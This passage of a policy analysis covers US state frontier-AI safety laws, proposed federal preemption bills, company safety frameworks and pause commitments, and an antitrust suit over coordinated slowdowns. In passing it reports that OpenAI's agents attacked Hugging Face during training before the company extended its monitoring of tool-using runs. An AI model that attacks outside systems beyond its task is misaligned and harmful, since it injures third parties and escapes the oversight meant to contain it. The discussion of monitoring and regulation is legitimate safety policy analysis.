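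Like the audits that California dropped, this one checks only whether a company followed its own framework. It doesn't assess whether the framework is good, so the hypothetical Birch would pass despite its lenient limit.

The audit would still settle some disputes that outsiders can't. An auditor with OpenAI's unredacted files could find out whether the company had assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards. Since a company will probably use one framework for every state, an Illinois audit that reported a deviation from that framework would give California's Attorney General evidence for a case under SB 53.

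California may yet require outside checks of its own. In September, Governor Newsom's order N-9-26 requested recommendations on independent verification, which were due in November. The baseline standards his office has recommended are not yet binding, and a general audit requirement would probably need a new statute. Another California measure, SB 813, relies on voluntary audits. These can help a careful company prove its claims to customers, but less careful competitors can decline them without penalty.

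### Following the strictest rule everywhere

If companies apply the strictest state's rule nationwide, one state can set a standard for all fifty. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks that California, New York and Illinois have together effectively set a national standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that SB 53 alone will do this, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, compares this to the EU's data protection regulation, which many global companies chose to follow worldwide to avoid running separate systems.

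The argument is strongest for work that a company does once. A developer trains one model, tests it once for a given danger, and publishes its framework on a website that people in every state can read. New York's requirement for more detail might add ten pages to that framework. Writing a shorter version for California would save almost nothing, and readers could compare the two to see what the company had left out. The same applies to Illinois's audits, because a customer in Texas will be able to read the published results.

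Companies can easily confine other duties to one jurisdiction. Once the New York and Illinois laws are in force, a company that learns of an incident at noon on 1 March must tell both states by noon on 4 March, but it can lawfully wait until 16 March to tell California. A company that sends the EU's AI Office a confidential full model report has no duty to send it to California. OpenAI already limits its six-monthly decisions on updating risk reports to models in the EU.

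The cost of delay matters most. If the EU's process held up a release by six weeks, a developer could start selling in America and release in Europe later. It would do so if six weeks of American sales were worth more than the trouble of running two schedules, as they almost certainly would be for a leading model. No state law imposes a waiting period, so there is no evidence yet from the states of how far companies would go to avoid one.

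The argument also does not help with developers below the states' compute threshold, because none of the three laws imposes a strict rule on them that they could apply elsewhere.

### State clauses that accept federal rules

The three states have also prepared for a federal reporting rule. CounselStack reproduces California's clause, which lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own incident reporting. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It doesn't have to require reports to the state. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will use the alternative can then satisfy California's reporting duty by following the federal document.

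KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same option for New York and Illinois. A developer that had an accident could then send one federal report instead of separate reports to Cal OES, New York's Department of Financial Services and two Illinois authorities.

This arrangement differs from preemption because the state chooses to accept the federal rule and can reverse that choice. Cal OES must withdraw a designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. The state can also punish a breach, since a developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to follow it.

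Illinois's clause on federal standards can excuse a developer from the whole state act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, whereas California's covers only incident reporting. But Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own. If Congress passed a reporting rule without an audit requirement, California could accept it but Illinois could not.

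### The executive branch

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a light national framework. Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from a larger bill. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

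An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a law violated the Constitution, for instance by unduly burdening commerce between states, or conflicted with existing federal law. The threat to funding and political pressure can both work without a lawsuit. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the administration pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

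Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the order did not stop the three frontier laws. In August 2026 KPMG still considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge those laws and whether the clauses accepting federal rules would protect them.

The administration has become more worried about the models themselves, a change CSIS traces to Anthropic's Mythos. After Mythos's restricted release in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June was much weaker, and set up a voluntary program in which companies give the government access to their models before release. A federal self-regulatory framework followed in the autumn. The Center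 for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under similar voluntary agreements with the five companies named earlier.

Federal testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency doesn't, so this testing could well find dangers that the developers missed. But a company can refuse to take part, and a voluntary program neither displaces state law nor sets a minimum standard. When the government wanted a binding restriction on particular models, it used export controls. According to CSIS, it issued a directive on 12 June that blocked people who aren't US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

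### The Great American AI Act

The most developed proposals in Congress come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the state laws do, and would have the federal government license private organizations to check them.

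The draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that time, states could not set stricter development rules than the federal ones, but they could still regulate how people use the models. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

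The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the plan as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' confidential information and would share the power to enforce the federal rules. A state would lose its own rules but could still help enforce the national ones, which would matter if a federal administration lost interest in doing so.

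Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the current floor into a ceiling while the technology was moving fast. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

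### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees.

The bill would address several of the weaknesses described in earlier sections more fully than any state law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The summary lists theft of model weights and loss of control among those incidents and doesn't mention injury as a condition, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have counted.

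The second tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would include the start-up with $400 million in revenue if it had spent that much, but not a company with no sales. These developers would need a framework and an annual compliance audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements could provide the fixed standard that the state laws lack.

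The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in this tier would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its anticipated benefits outweigh it. This is closer to a rule about results than anything in the state laws, but it could be very permissive. An assessor who valued a model's benefits at $200 billion and weighed risks by expected value could accept a 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 billion.

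If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No other part of the federal government could restrict a model on the same grounds.

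In return, the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state could argue that the word "new" protects existing laws, but the bill also forbids states to enforce such obligations, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this clause has no expiry date.

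Two kinds of state law would probably survive. The bill spares generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so California could likely continue its nuisance and unfair competition case against OpenAI. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers also seem to fall outside the three areas. Those protections matter because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found no route for whistleblowers in the July bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the June draft's provisions.

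The narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft and, according to Capitol Releases, endorsed the new bill.

### The November proposals

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, ahead of the full text, Targeted News Service reported. The update is meant to keep stronger state law in place, which would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. Its effect will depend largely on how the final text defines "stronger". If courts compared the laws duty by duty, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal bill were tougher overall. But if they compared whole statutes, a state might lose a strict rule because the rest of its law was weak.

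The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Effect on the state frontier laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 4 June | Overrides rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
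| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 23 July | Bars state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | Introduced; sent to committee |
| Updated FRONTIER Act | 19 November | Meant to keep stronger state law | Summary; bill text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November | Depends on text still to be written | Outline |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

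### One national rule or several

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must be a single, preemptive statute because a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The cost is real for AI regulation in general, since Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI-related state bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. The argument is much less convincing against the frontier laws, which share most of their wording and impose their heavier duties only on companies that can easily afford to file the same incident report three times.

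There are better arguments for a national rule. Congress can reach a developer that has no real connection to California, New York or Illinois. A federal agency can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and suspend a model nationwide. A national law would also answer the objection that voters in the other 47 states have no say in rules that companies end up following everywhere.

The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. CSIS regards them as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. Illinois's audits are a good example, since nobody yet knows whether enough competent auditors exist. A federal ceiling on state rules would end such experiments, perhaps before the first audit in 2028. It could also lock in a weak standard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes Governor Newsom's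 own view that the law "does a little, not enough" and points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance.

The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that preemption could leave developers answering to neither level of government for a time. Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, but a federal system would need tests for loss of control and certified assessors, which don't exist yet and could take years to develop. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

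A federal minimum would keep most of the benefits of a national rule. It would bind developers in all fifty states, and a state could still add requirements for every large developer within its jurisdiction, so the additions wouldn't favor one developer over another. The drawbacks are some duplicated paperwork and the risk that a single state writes a bad rule that companies then follow nationwide. For a handful of very large companies, these drawbacks seem modest, at least while the state laws remain as similar as they are now.

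## Whether the laws change the incentive to cut safety work

When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. With it, they would have "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". That phrase covers equal disclosure but not whether companies would do equal safety work. In December 2025 Anthropic added that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified.

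The wider claim, that such laws weaken the incentive to cut safety work, rests on four premises:

1. Developers cut safety work partly because they fear that rivals will get ahead.
2. The laws bind those rivals.
3. The laws fix a minimum amount of safety work.
4. A breach costs a developer more than it gains.

If all four are true, a developer knows that its rivals can't profitably do less than the minimum, so fear of losing to them gives it no reason to do less either. That fear could still lead it to cut safety work beyond the minimum.

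### Fear of rivals

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute.

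Such statements deserve some caution, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting carelessness. OpenAI's failure to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face seems to have had a lot to do with leaders not understanding the warning signs, and a law that binds rivals doesn't fix that misunderstanding.

Competition may still have affected how closely OpenAI watched its agents. Until the attack, the company did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It has since expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company short of chips and worried about a rival has an obvious reason to delay such monitoring.

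Whether disclosure is enough also depends on why a developer would cut testing. Some developers would willingly spend six weeks on testing if they knew that their rivals were doing the same. A disclosure law could give them reliable evidence of this, which might be enough. Others would release early even if every rival were careful, because that is when an early release wins the most customers. Only a penalty would change their decision. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma assumes that every developer belongs to the second group, which nobody has shown.

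### Which rivals, and what minimum

The laws cover the leading American developers well but cover cheaper or foreign models badly. How much this gap matters depends on how close the uncovered rivals are. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company with a six-month lead over its closest Chinese rival would keep most of that lead after one six-week delay for testing, but four such delays would use up nearly all of it. Fear of Chinese rivals is therefore a weak reason to skip any single test, though a better reason to resist a long series of them.

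The premise that the laws set a minimum is weaker. Neither state sets how much testing a developer must do or how much danger it may accept, so a rival can lawfully do less than a careful company does. The EU requires evaluation with state-of-the-art methods but lets the developer decide what results are acceptable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

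### What four weeks are worth

The premise about cost is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue can release a model four weeks early by skipping safety work the law requires, and that the early release raises its sales by 1% during those weeks and has no effect afterwards.

gain = $50 billion × 4/52 × 1% ≈ $38 million

Even if California were certain to impose its maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the company would keep about $37 million. A court would have to find 39 violations to eliminate the gain.

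The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion. The company breaks even when the chance of that fine, multiplied by its size, equals the gain:

chance × $1.5 billion = $38 million, so chance ≈ 2.6%

A company that cared only about expected profit would therefore do the work if it thought skipping it carried more than about a 1 in 39 chance of paying the full fine. It seems easy for a regulator to create that much risk, but the figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

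| Change to the assumptions | Gain from early release | Break-even chance of a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $38 million | 2.6% |
| Only half of the extra revenue is profit | $19 million | 1.3% |
| Skipping the work also saves $31 million | $69 million | 4.6% |
| Sales rise by 10% for four weeks | $385 million | 26% |
| The 1% rise lasts a year | $500 million | 33% |

A company that spent $2 billion a year on the computing it monitors would save the $31 million in four weeks by dropping monitoring like OpenAI's. The last row may be the most realistic for business customers, who build products around a model and are reluctant to switch.

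Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it, $150 million, the break-even chance in the first row would rise to about 26%. In the last row, even a certain fine of that size would not deter the company. A manager who has to meet this quarter's target will also give less weight to a fine that arrives after years of litigation.

The sum also leaves out legal fees, lost trust and the cost of an accident that the skipped work would have prevented, all of which make a breach less attractive. So does the AI Office's power to seek a model's withdrawal, which the sum omits too. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's sales, four weeks off the market there could cost up to $770 million, about 20 times the original gain.

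The largest problem with this calculation is the assumption that releasing early breaks a rule. In California it usually wouldn't, unless the company had promised the skipped work in its framework. The company could also release in America first and finish the work the EU requires before releasing in Europe. It would then earn about $31 million of the $38 million with no risk of an EU fine for releasing too soon.

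### Promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the firmest safety promises in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels, and required it to pause if those measures weren't ready.

Version 3.0 dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which dates from July, explains why. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic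 writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

An Anthropic executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet the July policy says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up a binding promise because of what rivals might do, which is good evidence that fear of rivals weakens safety commitments.

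The decision is also some evidence that the laws don't remove the incentive to cut safety work. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for holding competitors to the same rules, but with the law in force, it still decided that it couldn't commit to limits its rivals didn't share. The evidence is incomplete because New York's law was not yet in effect and the Commission could not yet enforce the EU's rules. But the decision was consistent with what SB 53 does, since neither state law would stop a rival from going ahead while Anthropic paused.

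Anthropic predicted in December that nobody could abandon commitments quietly, and that held in this case, since the company published and explained its new policy. SB 53 deserves little credit, because the promise was in a voluntary policy and not in the framework that the law makes binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the honesty but concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Version 3.1 later clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but any company can do that.

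Anthropic wasn't alone, since the Future of Life Institute found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor behaves worse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, the company could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust only if it

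- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Its rationale is sensible. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help protects few people and inconveniences legitimate users. But the rival might fix or withdraw its model later, and OpenAI may have many more users. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself.

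Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 90. If a rival released a comparable model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41 and still meet the requirement to stay more protective. A third developer with the same clause could do likewise. Neither would go below the rival's score, but the least careful company would set the level for all of them, except where the condition about overall risk prevents it.

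Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, mostly commit it to do more in certain circumstances. Its two commitments to delay apply only to what the policy calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Its commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

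| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | What one careless rival could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Commitment lapses if the rival catches up |
| All competitors with highly capable models can show strong safety | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying as needed | Commitment no longer applies |
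| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Nothing |

The first two rows don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A common floor exists to deal with this case, in which Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing under the policy.

### Whether the laws permit such clauses

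The state laws seem to allow a developer to put a clause like OpenAI's in its binding framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and nothing in the ten required topics prevents it from making them depend on what a competitor does. A company that relaxed its safeguards under the clause would still be following its framework, so it might not have to publish a revised version and explain the change.

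OpenAI hasn't gone that far. Its voluntary policy has a clause about rivals, but the framework that serves as its legal document under SB 53 does not. In that framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and the promise would still bind the company if it used the clause. It also measures a model's help to a novice weapon-maker against the tools of 2021, so a reckless release by a rival in 2026 can't make OpenAI's own model look harmless by comparison. But OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

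A signatory of the EU Code would find such a clause harder to use, because it would have to persuade the AI Office that looser safeguards still met the state of the art and kept risk acceptable. The Code's shortcut for models as safe as an existing "reference" model wouldn't help, because a model can't serve as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

### Disclosure as a different route

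Supporters of SB 53 can argue that disclosure changes companies' behavior indirectly, without relying on the whole argument about a safety floor. Once companies publish their safety practices, journalists can embarrass the careless ones, customers can leave them, prosecutors can hold them to what they published, and legislators can learn what to require next.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with its framework only because both were public. But OpenAI kept releasing models after the first accusation, and the Midas Project later had new complaints. Exposure had more effect in the summer of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early signs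 that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reports. Fear probably influenced OpenAI as much as embarrassment did, and neither resulted from a transparency report.

Customers may not press developers to prevent harm to outsiders, which is the reason governments regulate. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that might break into its own systems, and a detailed system card can help it choose. But it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a biological weapon, since most of the victims would be other people.

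Courts have done more, although California's case against OpenAI rests on older consumer and nuisance laws. Prosecutors can test a company's published assurances against the facts, so its lawyers have a reason to advise publishing fewer of them.

Later legislation provides the best evidence for the indirect account. About nine months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois took California's model and added a compulsory audit. A legislature can more easily require audits of a framework once every large developer has one. But much of the later pressure for stronger rules followed the Hugging Face attack, which became public because the victim announced it.

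Disclosure could also reassure developers about one another. Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, and that it hopes other developers will invest in showing they are careful. Transparency reports are an obvious place for this. But Anthropic couldn't judge the strength of a rival's safety argument from a short summary of a biological risk test, and a company below the compute threshold doesn't have to publish even that.

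All these routes are slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that transparency and verification may not protect the public from unexpected dangers in a fast-moving field, and that a federal law should let experts respond to an imminent catastrophe. Bad press can lead a company to test its next model better, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

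### Whether the minimum becomes the norm

Some critics of minimum standards worry that companies will do only what the law requires. If a law required two weeks of testing, a company that used to spend six might cut back to two, and could still truthfully tell its customers that it complied.

SB 53 does not set a number of weeks for safety work, so companies are less likely to settle on a legal minimum than they would be under a stricter law. The greater danger is that they keep their binding frameworks vague and put their ambitious promises in voluntary policies.

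On the other hand, companies do some safety work beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI's system card for Astra contained far more than California requires. The same Anthropic policy that dropped the promise to pause now requires the company to write regular risk reports, show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review is close to the audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

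These additions mostly concern disclosure and checking. Anthropic describes the safety goals in its new roadmaps as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will grade itself. Its voluntary policy has therefore come to resemble SB 53, disclosing more about the company's practices and setting fewer fixed limits on them. There is no good evidence that the law caused this change, which the company attributes to competition.

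### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No law required the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The same essay proposed principles for legislation.

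Amodei wrote that no incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

For the hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a six-week release delay would cost about $58 million for every 1% of sales lost during those weeks. The real cost to Anthropic is unknown. It has delayed the start of training rather than a finished product, so it might recover some of the time later, and customers can still use its current models.

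Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no company can slow down unless the law slows its rivals too. But Anthropic was in a good position to delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A leader can give up six weeks more easily than a company in third place. OpenAI had also slowed some of its own training that summer, which reduced the risk of going first.

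Rivals can't rely much on one voluntary delay, because Anthropic can shorten or skip the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had made this point about the summer's slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei apparently agrees that restraint by one company isn't enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed legislation covers testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

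### The antitrust suit

If one company can't safely slow down alone and the law doesn't slow its rivals, the companies might try to agree to slow down together, but that carries its own legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

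The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs place most of the coordination on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that day, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by laboratory employees as an early step.

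An antitrust violation may be difficult to prove, because American law requires an actual agreement and executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily made one. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A statute that required every developer to spend six weeks on testing would therefore avoid their complaint. Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies wary of discussing their safety schedules with one another. It might also make them wary of promising, as Anthropic has, to hold back if competitors do the same, because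 a plaintiff could portray such a promise as an invitation to collude.
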